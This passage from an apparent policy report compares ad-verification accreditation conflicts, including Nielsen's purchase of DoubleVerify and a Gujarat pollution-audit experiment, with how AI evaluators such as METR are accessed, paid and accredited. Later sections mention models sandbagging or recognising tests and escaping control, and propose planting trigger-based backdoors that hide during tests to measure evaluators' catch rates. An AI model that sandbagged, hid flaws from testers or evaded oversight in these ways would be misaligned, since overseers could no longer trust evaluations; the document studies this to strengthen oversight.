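Vendors pay for MRC audits, but the council chooses the accountants, so a vendor cannot pick a lenient firm. A vendor can still leave the process, which would lose the accountants the work. Barrett Media's columnist once managed the audits at Arbitron, the radio ratings company, with a budget of about $2 million a year. He admits he padded the budget and spent some of it on unrelated research. He also recalls shouting and swearing at the auditors when they found that Arbitron had violated the standards, but he does not say they ever changed a finding.

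The council has close ties to its main auditor, Ernst & Young. Ivie, the council's chief executive, was a partner at the firm, where he ran the MRC audits in the 1990s, and the firm still does most of them. He might hesitate to criticise or replace former colleagues, but he also knows what a careful audit looks like and where an auditor might cut corners. There is no public evidence that the relationship weakened an audit, and the council has long used other large firms as well.

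As safeguards, the council has independent accountants return every year, so a fault that one audit misses may turn up in the next, and it keeps none of the audit fee. Its sanctions against Nielsen are the best evidence that, at least for audience panels, paying for an audit does not buy a favourable result.

TAG has weaker protection against conflicts of interest. Companies choose their own audit firms or vouch for their own compliance, and TAG collects dues from the companies whose seals it might withdraw. One safeguard, according to PPC Land, is that each company must appoint a compliance officer who reports to someone outside the operations under review, though that officer still works for the company.

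The clearest error in a payer's favour is the $1.2 billion overstatement in the report on American savings, which TAG produced with its founding associations. Apparently nobody with a reason to object checked the subtraction before publication. Nothing suggests the mistake was deliberate, and TAG did not repeat it in the European report.

### Seven cents per thousand ads

Vendors have their own incentives, as DoubleVerify's accounts show. Of its $748.3 million in revenue in 2025, advertisers paid $427.3 million for "activation" (tools that act before or during the purchase of an ad, such as pre-bid filters) and $249.7 million for measurement. Publishers and platforms paid the remaining $71.3 million.

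Advertisers' fees depend mainly on volume. DoubleVerify measured 9.5 trillion ads in 2025 and received $677 million from advertisers, or about 7 cents per thousand ads, which matches the average fee in its results for the year (DoubleVerify 2026). On a campaign that costs $5 per thousand impressions, that fee equals about 1.4 percent of what the advertiser pays for the ads.

A vendor that charges by volume may have a small incentive to let bots through, because a blocked ad never needs measuring. If 1 percent of the 9.5 trillion ads were invalid and DoubleVerify charged for every one, it would have earned less than $7 million from them, under 1 percent of its revenue. Losing two of its hundred largest customers over a scandal would cost it more, since those customers paid an average of $4.5 million each.

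Pressure from those customers is a more plausible source of bias. A vendor could help an agency meet its 1 percent benchmark by classifying doubtful traffic as valid. No public document shows a vendor doing this, and an advertiser that pays for its own verification may prefer a stricter vendor.

Selling to both advertisers and publishers creates a similar problem. A publisher earns more when a vendor finds fewer bots on its pages. DoubleVerify's revenue from publishers and platforms grew by 25 percent in 2025, while its total revenue grew by 14 percent. But advertisers still provide nine-tenths of its revenue, so openly favouring publishers would put its main business at risk. In Adalytics' 2025 study, a tool that Integral Ad Science sold to publishers labelled 17 percent of declared bots as human. Publishers might welcome such errors, but the study doesn't show whether they came from leniency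 or poor engineering.

Vendors also need the platforms' cooperation. DoubleVerify measures ads on Meta, Google, TikTok and other platforms under a separate agreement with each, and a platform that disliked its findings could make the next agreement less generous. Again, this gives vendors a motive to soften their reports, but there is no known case of one doing so. A more basic problem, which has been demonstrated, is that vendors have calculated their YouTube figures from data that Google supplied, so they could repeat Google's errors without any pressure from Google.

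Verification vendors can use reports of either rising or falling fraud to promote their services. In July 2026, a few months after reporting a surge in fraud schemes on connected television, DoubleVerify announced that rates of fraud and invalid traffic had fallen by 41 percent in North America. Both reports can be true, but advertisers have more reason to buy protection when fraud is rising, and they may take a decline as a sign that it works.

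### New owners

In August 2026 Nielsen agreed to buy DoubleVerify for about $2.15 billion, according to PPC Land's *Nielsen acquires DoubleVerify for $2.15 billion in all-cash deal* (2026). The trade publication afaqs! reported in early December that the purchase was complete. The deal puts a leading bot-detection company inside the dominant television ratings company. PPC Land cites an industry study estimating that Nielsen holds 85 to 90 percent of the American national television measurement market, which the study values at $1.5 billion to $2 billion a year. On those figures, Nielsen would earn about $1.3 billion or more a year from that market, well over DoubleVerify's total revenue.

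Much of Nielsen's money comes from companies that sell ads. After the August announcement, Dhalluin (2026) objected in *Who watches the watchers?* that DoubleVerify, which grades ad space, would belong to Nielsen, which sells ratings to the sellers of that space. Dhalluin owns a business in the same field, but it is easy to see how the ownership could influence the grades. A network negotiating a large ratings contract with Nielsen could complain about DoubleVerify's verdicts on its streaming service, and Nielsen's managers would have a reason to listen.

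The deal also removes a cross-check. An advertiser could previously compare Nielsen's audience figures with an unrelated company's count of valid impressions. DoubleVerify's chief executive, Mark Zagorski, wants to combine them into "a single currency". This would save advertisers from reconciling two sets of numbers, but people often discover errors by noticing discrepancies between them.

Nielsen and DoubleVerify say they will preserve DoubleVerify's detection of invalid traffic under open, independent standards. The deal is too recent for any evidence of whether they have. The code of conduct that the council's board adopted in 2008 treats common ownership of a member and a measurement service as a conflict, but Nielsen cannot be a member, so the wording does not cover its ownership of another measurement service. The council would also find it harder to sanction DoubleVerify if Nielsen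 merged its product with DoubleVerify's and advertisers came to depend on the combined product.

The Canadian private equity firm Novacap had already agreed in September 2025 to buy Integral Ad Science for about $1.9 billion, according to Willkie (2025), Novacap's law firm. Novacap does not sell television ratings, so the conflict is less direct. But the deal took Integral Ad Science off the stock market, and PPC Land reports that DoubleVerify's shares were to be delisted when its own sale closed. Private companies need not publish the kind of accounts that reveal how much DoubleVerify earned from publishers, so outsiders will find these conflicts harder to judge at a time when ownership makes them more important.

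### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Nobody has run a controlled test in advertising of who should pay for audits. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator to change how factories hire their auditors (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The factory chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollutants in its air and water. The rules barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 to carry out, so some auditors were evidently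 not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 factories, most of them textile plants, in 2009 and 2010. About half kept the old system. For the other half, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements without warning. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
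- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the back-checks most closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

The researchers then compared auditors' reports with back-checks in both groups.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
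| Back-check readings for the same particles just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

"Just below" means 75 to 100 percent of the limit. Under the old system, auditors placed factories in this range regardless of what they emitted. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them, as the remaining gap between 39 and 14 percent shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This rules out the explanation that the reform simply attracted better auditors.

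Factories also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the drop mostly in water pollution. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and limiting the influence of such readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest factories, which faced the most severe penalties. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up more than 70 percent of the regulator's actions against factories at over ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of those against factories just above it.

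The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Auditors' pollution readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some evidence that the bonus mattered by itself. The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

### What carries over to advertising

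Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every market they knew of, the audited party hires its auditor directly. The Media Rating Council is at least a partial exception, because it selects and hires the accountants itself. The Gujarat result therefore supports the council's earlier decision to do so, and does not show that its audits are corrupt.

TAG's audited seal looks more like the old system in Gujarat, since the company chooses the auditor, pays the bill and can switch auditors the next year. Gujarat's rate of false reports may not hold for TAG, whose auditors may charge enough to do the work and may value their reputations more. Nobody is known to repeat a random sample of TAG audits, so TAG's rate is unknown.

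Verification vendors correspond to the auditors in Gujarat, and the sites and platforms that sell ads correspond to the factories, which paid their own auditors. An advertiser that hires a vendor to check a publisher avoids that conflict of interest. The conflict returns when a publisher pays a vendor to assess the publisher's own traffic, or when an agency picks the vendor whose numbers will determine whether the agency met its target.

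Back-checks are the hardest part to copy, because a second vendor may miss the same disguised bots as the first, whereas a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Planting bots would solve this problem, because the tester would know the right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. They considered back-checks a good substitute because pollution varies on its own.

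Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could shut a factory down. The council and TAG can only withdraw an approval, so advertisers have to add to the penalty by refusing to pay or by moving their budgets, as Procter & Gamble threatened to do in 2017. Without that threat, more accurate audits might not reduce the problem.

### Did accreditation entrench the conflicts?

Most of these conflicts would exist without accreditation. Vendors could still charge by volume, sell to both sides and depend on platforms' data. The council avoided one conflict by choosing the auditors itself.

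Accreditation by the Media Rating Council left some commercial ties in place. The council accredited DoubleVerify while the company was selling to both advertisers and publishers, and accreditation of a metric reveals little about the business that produces it. The Trustworthy Accountability Group (TAG) added new ties, since the associations that founded it also recommend its seal and help produce the studies that promote the seal.

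Check My Ads also suggests that certification may keep new competitors out, but it names no company that was excluded. Audits must be harder for a small vendor to afford than for Nielsen. However, VideoAmp remains an approved television currency after leaving the council's process, and Adalytics has expanded without accreditation. Exclusion is therefore the weaker part of the argument that certification entrenches incumbents.

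Accreditation probably helped existing conflicts of interest to last by lending vendors credibility. Advertisers who take it as proof of independence have less reason to ask who owns a vendor or who else pays it. In 2023, Google cited its accreditations to answer a complaint they did not cover. When Zagorski promoted the sale to Nielsen, he described DoubleVerify's signals as MRC-accredited, although the accreditation dated from before the sale and could not address the new owner's interests. There is no proof, however, that these conflicts distorted a particular audit.

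## How AI evaluators work and who accredits them in 2026

Most organisations that evaluate advanced AI models are not accredited to do so. The developer decides which evaluators get access, what they see and often what they may publish. The best-documented evaluator is METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced models and has reviewed several safety reports from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

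### METR's verdict on Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, sets out the company's case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight claims. A reviewer can reject some of these and still accept the conclusion. Anthropic claims, for example, that its models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that it is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most kinds of misalignment.

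*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

Their best guess was that Anthropic had correctly concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

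A verdict that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes outdated as models improve. By the time METR published its verdict, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, which METR had tested in September for a different purpose.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this. METR's review discloses it, but readers have to trust METR's judgment because they cannot see the examples.

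In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on an earlier report, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests of the model, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

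That review had a practical effect. METR published its assessment of the original report together with an updated version that covered corrections it expected Anthropic to make. But the headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would have been accurate in both May and October, and it would have left out the finding that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish its conclusion.

### Who pays METR and who controls what it publishes

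Donors pay for most of METR's work, and METR (2026) publishes progress reports on it. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its largest study of the company, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units developers use to meter model use. METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data.

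METR therefore has no audit fee to lose, but it needs access that only the developer can provide. The terms of that access changed considerably in autumn 2026.

| METR's work, by date of publication | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5, September | The model for ten working days, among other evidence | Could review and edit METR's draft; METR approved the final version |
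| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto publication or redact any part |
| Study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, November | Internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |

For the September test, METR (2026) gave the model five tasks to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. The summary appeared in Anthropic's own safety document for the model, where METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any threshold in its policies, or to assess the model's alignment. A reader who saw METR's name there could easily have assumed that it had examined more.

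Anthropic did not use its veto over the October misalignment review. Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that they changed some wording and other small points but none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about that review but weaker evidence about the arrangement, because the public would not normally learn of a review that a company had blocked.

Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it said it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. The company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

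The November study shows how much that remaining power matters. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Bot Mutiny puts the effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, or roughly 27 person-weeks over the eleven weeks.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. One of their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the data. Few outsiders could have produced any estimate, because the study relied on records Anthropic does not publish.

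METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that relies on it, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

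In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic sets such thresholds in its own safety policy, and it had changed the one for automated AI research since its previous risk report. METR can publish its disagreement but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

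### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, it has close ties to Anthropic, and Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges was responding to a September essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

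METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with staff from AI developers. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw, since an accountant could not normally audit someone they had lived with or dated.

METR's reviews are unflattering, which counts against the idea that these ties have silenced it. But a reviewer reluctant to harm friends might also criticise the evidence and then accept the conclusion. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can end the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

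Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could clearly verify or refute.

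If Cotra is right, a more independent evaluator would not solve the problem, since it too would have to rely on judgement. Her argument is also a reason to worry about redactions, because other researchers can improve a judgement only if they can see the evidence behind it. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said of the October announcement that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

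### An outside auditor by 31 December

Demand for evaluators is about to rise. On 29 September 2026, several AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the White House, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

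The companies must therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards arrive, although they would normally want to know the criteria before choosing someone qualified to apply them. And because the January standards concern the developers' controls, they may not settle who is qualified to check those controls.

The auditors do not appear to need a licence or accreditation. Anthropic describes the pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could cover very different kinds of work. An accounting firm that only checks whether a developer follows its written procedures might satisfy the pledge, as might a specialist laboratory that only tests the developer's models.

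There is no public test for evaluators, so each company applies its own. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in assessing advanced models, including knowledge of how evaluations go wrong. It also says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally.

These are sensible criteria, but Anthropic currently decides who meets them. Besides METR, it has chosen SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had announced a joint business group to bring Claude to corporate customers. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in the success of the models it is evaluating. An accreditor would have to decide whether that interest disqualifies Accenture.

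Congress could set qualifications for evaluators by law, but a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating there would not have done so. Politico published the draft on 16 October. The Next Web reported in "Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash" (October 2026) that evaluators would need no licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten.

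Neither the bill nor the accord seems to require evaluators to hold a licence, so the two differ less on qualifications than they first appear to. But companies and the White House can tighten a voluntary pledge in a few weeks, whereas a federal statute is much harder to change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged the bill stronger in some ways and weaker in others than the Frontier Act, on which it was based. Given how much state law the bill would have displaced, he did not think it clearly better than passing nothing.

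It is reasonable to oppose licensing AI evaluators now, because few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, and a demanding licence might exclude some of them or protect the first few to qualify from competition. A regulator would also struggle to write an examination because the field has no settled methods. But without a licence or a credible substitute, a developer can hire a weak evaluator and truthfully say that its model was evaluated externally.

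### What the existing schemes accredit

Several schemes could provide part of that substitute. They differ in whether they evaluate an assessor's competence, a developer's processes or test results.

| Scheme | What it judges | Who pays | What is public | How approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's AI Tester Accreditation Programme | The testing firm's competence and capacity | No fee for the firm | The criteria and the limits of accreditation | Expires after 12 months unless renewed |
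| ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 | The certifier's competence; the certifier then judges a developer's processes | The developer pays the certifier, which pays the accreditor | Scope and status, but usually not audit reports | The accreditor suspends, narrows or withdraws it |
| EU AI Act | The assessor's competence and independence; the assessor then judges a system's documents and sometimes tests it | The developer pays the assessor | A list of approved assessors and their tasks | A national authority restricts, suspends or withdraws it |
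| UK roadmap | The competence of individual professionals, under the current plan | Government funds early work | Plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework | No scheme yet |

The Singapore programme comes closest to accrediting AI evaluators specifically. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit set up by a Singapore government agency, designed it for companies that test generative AI applications, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot. According to the foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, a firm must offer testing as a service, not just sell test software. Assessors compare the firm's claimed services with technical guidelines, such as a government starter kit for testing applications built on language models. They also look at its track record, finances and operational capacity, and expect it to commit to doing business in Singapore.

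The foundation acknowledges that testing by an accredited firm does not guarantee that an AI system is safe. A test covers an agreed set of risks at one moment. It does not cover later changes, differences in deployment or problems that arise when the system connects to other companies' products. If the bank replaced the model behind its chatbot a month after the test, the result would no longer describe what customers were using. The bank would also still be responsible for deciding whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

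The foundation charges nothing because it wants to keep the barrier to entry low while there are few testers. It also offers to introduce accredited firms to potential customers, which may help competent newcomers but means the foundation both judges testers and promotes them. Developers also have a say in the foundation. When the Singapore government launched it in 2023, the government named Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce among the premier members that would help set its direction.

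The foundation planned to open the programme in the third quarter of 2026. In its pre-launch description, it names no accredited firms and gives no procedure for withdrawing approval during the year. If a tester's methods proved faulty in the second month, the only stated safeguard would be that the tester must reapply ten months later. The foundation also does not say that it checks firms' competence by giving them a system with known faults.

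### Certifying a developer's processes

The international standards route has more layers. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage AI, such as by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and correcting problems. A developer hires a certification company to audit it against that standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out requirements for certification companies, such as having auditors who understand AI. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, decides whether a certification company meets those requirements.

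The accreditation bodies read files and also send assessors to watch certifiers conduct audits, where they can see if an auditor overlooks something. They also evaluate one another under international agreements, so that a certificate issued in one country is recognized in others.

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, a certification company accredited by ANAB, had certified its AI management system. The certificate covers how the company is run, not what its models can do. It doesn't conflict with METR's criticisms of the risk reports, because a company can have a sound procedure for assessing risk and still draw a poor inference from a small survey.

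An accredited certifier may likewise be unable to test a model. Accreditation bodies have another standard, ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories, and it suits technical evaluators better. It requires a laboratory to show that its methods are valid and, where possible, to compare its results with those of other laboratories. For a chemical laboratory, this can mean analysing a sample whose composition the organiser of the comparison already knows. AI evaluators have few such agreed reference cases, which is a more practical form of Cotra's objection.

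### Assessors under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, some high-risk AI systems must pass an outside assessment before anyone can sell them in the EU, and only a "notified body" may carry it out. To become one, a firm applies to an authority in its own country, which examines the firm's independence, expertise, staffing and insurance.

The firm can support its application with a certificate from the national accreditation body. If it does, the European Commission and other member states have two weeks to object instead of two months. A public authority still makes the final decision.

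BSI, the British standards organisation, is an example of how an established assessor can enter this market. Its Dutch subsidiary is already a notified body for medical devices. If a company wants to sell software that uses AI to find tumours in X-rays, a medical-device assessor can check the AI requirements as part of the same procedure, provided the authorities have examined the assessor's independence and AI expertise. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The Act forbids notified bodies from offering consultancy that conflicts with their independence, so BSI could not advise the company on the software's design and then approve it.

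These assessors can look at results as well as processes. If a notified body is not satisfied with the developer's tests, it must run adequate tests itself. If other means have failed, it can also request access to the trained model, including its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour). The law gives the assessor of a medical product access that METR had to negotiate for.

The Commission can investigate doubts about a notified body's competence, and the national authority can restrict or withdraw its status. To protect customers who relied on the body, some of its certificates can remain valid for nine months after withdrawal if the authorities see no risk and another assessor takes responsibility for them.

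The scheme is strict but limited in scope, because developers may assess their own compliance for most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. General-purpose models such as Claude fall under separate rules, which the Commission enforces through its AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with those rules, calls in many cases for "adequately qualified" external evaluators but does not require them to be accredited. The EU therefore has no system for approving evaluators of general-purpose models, although it has a developed one for approving assessors of products that may use those models, such as X-ray software.

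### Britain starts with the people

In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology compared three approaches: certifying or registering individual AI assurance professionals, certifying particular assurance processes, and having UKAS accredit assurance companies. It decided to begin with the first, which it considered most promising because the other two depend on technical standards that are still immature.

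The department planned a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills assessors need. It also wanted the consortium to work out what information developers should give assessors. The government set aside £11 million for a fund to develop new assurance methods.

This order makes sense if the field lacks methods to standardise. A code of ethics could require evaluators to disclose when a developer has edited their text. But a qualified individual may still work for a company that accepts a narrow scope or a veto over publication, and registering the individual would not change those terms. Until the consortium produces a working register, developers also cannot use the roadmap to tell a competent British evaluator from an incompetent one.

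### Assurance levels and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the most detailed plan for accrediting the evaluators of the most advanced models. It calls for outside auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' claims about safety and security. It defines "frontier" systems as those no more than a year behind the best. Several contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify AI, including METR and the safety company UL Solutions, and could gain influence or business from more auditing. The paper notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

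It proposes that auditors examine whole companies as well as models. A model can cause harm inside a company even if it is never released, and a test of one component can miss a weakness in how the components interact. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and wider social effects such as addiction to AI.

Four AI Assurance Levels would tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

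- **AAL-1** represents the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and speak mainly about a particular system. The paper recommends it as a baseline for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the organisation. It is the near-term goal for the leading developers.
- **AAL-3** would go further, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
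- **AAL-4** would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

METR's work in the autumn of 2026 suggests why such labels would help. The October review relied on a document Anthropic had written, so it seems to belong near the bottom of the scale. The November study drew on interviews and internal data, which is closer to AAL-2, although it covered one question rather than the whole company. Both appeared under METR's name within about two weeks of each other, and a casual reader could easily give them equal weight.

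The levels describe only the depth of an audit, so a developer might advertise that it had undergone an AAL-2 audit even if the audit found serious failings. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit reports to follow a standard structure that states the scope, level, conclusions and reasoning. They accept that the public may get only a redacted version, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the full report.

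They also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to expire automatically when one of them fails. METR's October verdict is a natural candidate because it assumed that the models' capabilities were limited. Under this rule, the verdict would expire if a much more capable model appeared, and Anthropic could no longer cite it.

The paper recommends accrediting auditors through a programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities, so an organisation might qualify to judge biological risks but not information security. The tiers would suit a field in which organisations as different as SecureBio, Accenture and METR all do work described as evaluation. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and staff would have to observe a waiting period when moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard terms would make it harder for companies to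 shop for a lenient auditor. The paper also calls for new ways of paying auditors.

The "AI evaluation ecosystem" would set up this programme, so evaluators would help write the rules for their own accreditation. Brundage and colleagues therefore add an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, to inspect the accounting firms that audit listed companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its final standards.

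Its independence would depend partly on who funds it. The paper separately recommends public assessments of audit quality, and it lists AI companies among the possible funders of those assessments, alongside philanthropists, investors and insurers. To create demand for audits without a general legal mandate, it also proposes writing audit requirements into government purchasing and clarifying what insurance must cover.

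The plan still faces the technical problem that Cotra describes. An accreditor could start approving auditors for the two lower levels now, since some organisations already do roughly that kind of work. But nobody can yet qualify for the level at which an auditor could rule out deception by the developer.

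## Design rules for accrediting AI evaluators

Experience with ad verification accreditation suggests eight rules for accrediting AI evaluators. Several need adapting because an AI accreditor faces problems that the Media Rating Council (MRC) never had.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Accreditors cannot rely on outcomes to tell competent AI evaluators from incompetent ones. Bots load ads every day, so an advertiser can count them, compare vendors and ask for its money back. Severe AI harm, by contrast, is rare, and some of it would be irreversible. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risks". *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes these as incidents in which a model contributes to mass casualties or property damage, for example by escaping its developer's control.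 An incompetent evaluator could approve dangerous models for years before one caused such an incident, and until then its record would look as good as a competent evaluator's.

Access is also harder to get. Anyone can check a public website by loading it, but an evaluator needs the developer's permission to examine a model's training or internal workings, and there are few developers to ask. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people evaluate the safety of the most advanced models full-time, and that they rarely get more than a few weeks per test. Auditors in other fields often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of their yearly fees. An evaluator that earned all its fees equally from the six companies in the White House accord would get about 17 percent from each.

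AI models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual, or deliberately do badly to hide a dangerous ability (sandbagging). Developers can spoil a test by training later models on its questions, and according to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to guarantee that they won't.

### Test evaluators with planted flaws

Adalytics could measure a catch rate because it knew in advance which traffic came from bots. The MRC's auditors cannot do this for disguised bots. An accreditor can measure AI evaluators' catch rates by giving the evaluators systems with known flaws.

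An evaluator that misses a fraction *p* of all flaws has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of finding all *n* independent planted flaws. If it misses 5 percent, its chance of a perfect score on 60 flaws is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 percent. An accreditor that sees a perfect score on 60 flaws can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true miss rate is below about 5 percent. Lowering that bound to 1 percent requires about 300 flaws, because 0.99^300 is about 4.9 percent. A single miss raises the bound considerably.

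| Planted flaws | Highest plausible miss rate after no misses | After one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 21.6% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The calculation assumes the cases are independent. Testing an evaluator on sixty copies of one hidden flaw shows only whether it can find that flaw. The test also needs systems without flaws, because an evaluator that reported a flaw in every system would never miss one.

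Documents are the easiest place for an accreditor to plant a flaw. The accreditor could write a mock safety report containing an error like the miscounted survey response that METR found in Anthropic's report. It could also hide an incident, such as an AI agent getting around a restriction, in the logs of the agent's work.

Flaws in the models themselves are harder to plant. An accreditor could retrain an openly published model, which it can modify without a developer's help, to write insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain company. It would then measure how often the flaw appears, so that it can check evaluators' results. For a harder version, the accreditor could retrain the model to hide the flaw whenever a prompt looks like a test. Retraining may leave traces that a naturally occurring flaw would not, and evaluators might learn to look for them. The accreditor can reduce this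 problem by also retraining the sound models on harmless material. Developers could add older models with real faults that were discovered after release but never made public.

Evaluators should not know which jobs are tests. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* (Aobdia and Petacchi) found that partners in the largest American accounting firms could predict when their firm's internal inspectors would come and which audit they would choose, and that their teams concentrated their effort on that audit. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work where feasible, an approach taken from forensic laboratories. This is easiest when evaluators have only online access to a model, and much harder when they work inside a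 developer's offices and know which model they are testing.

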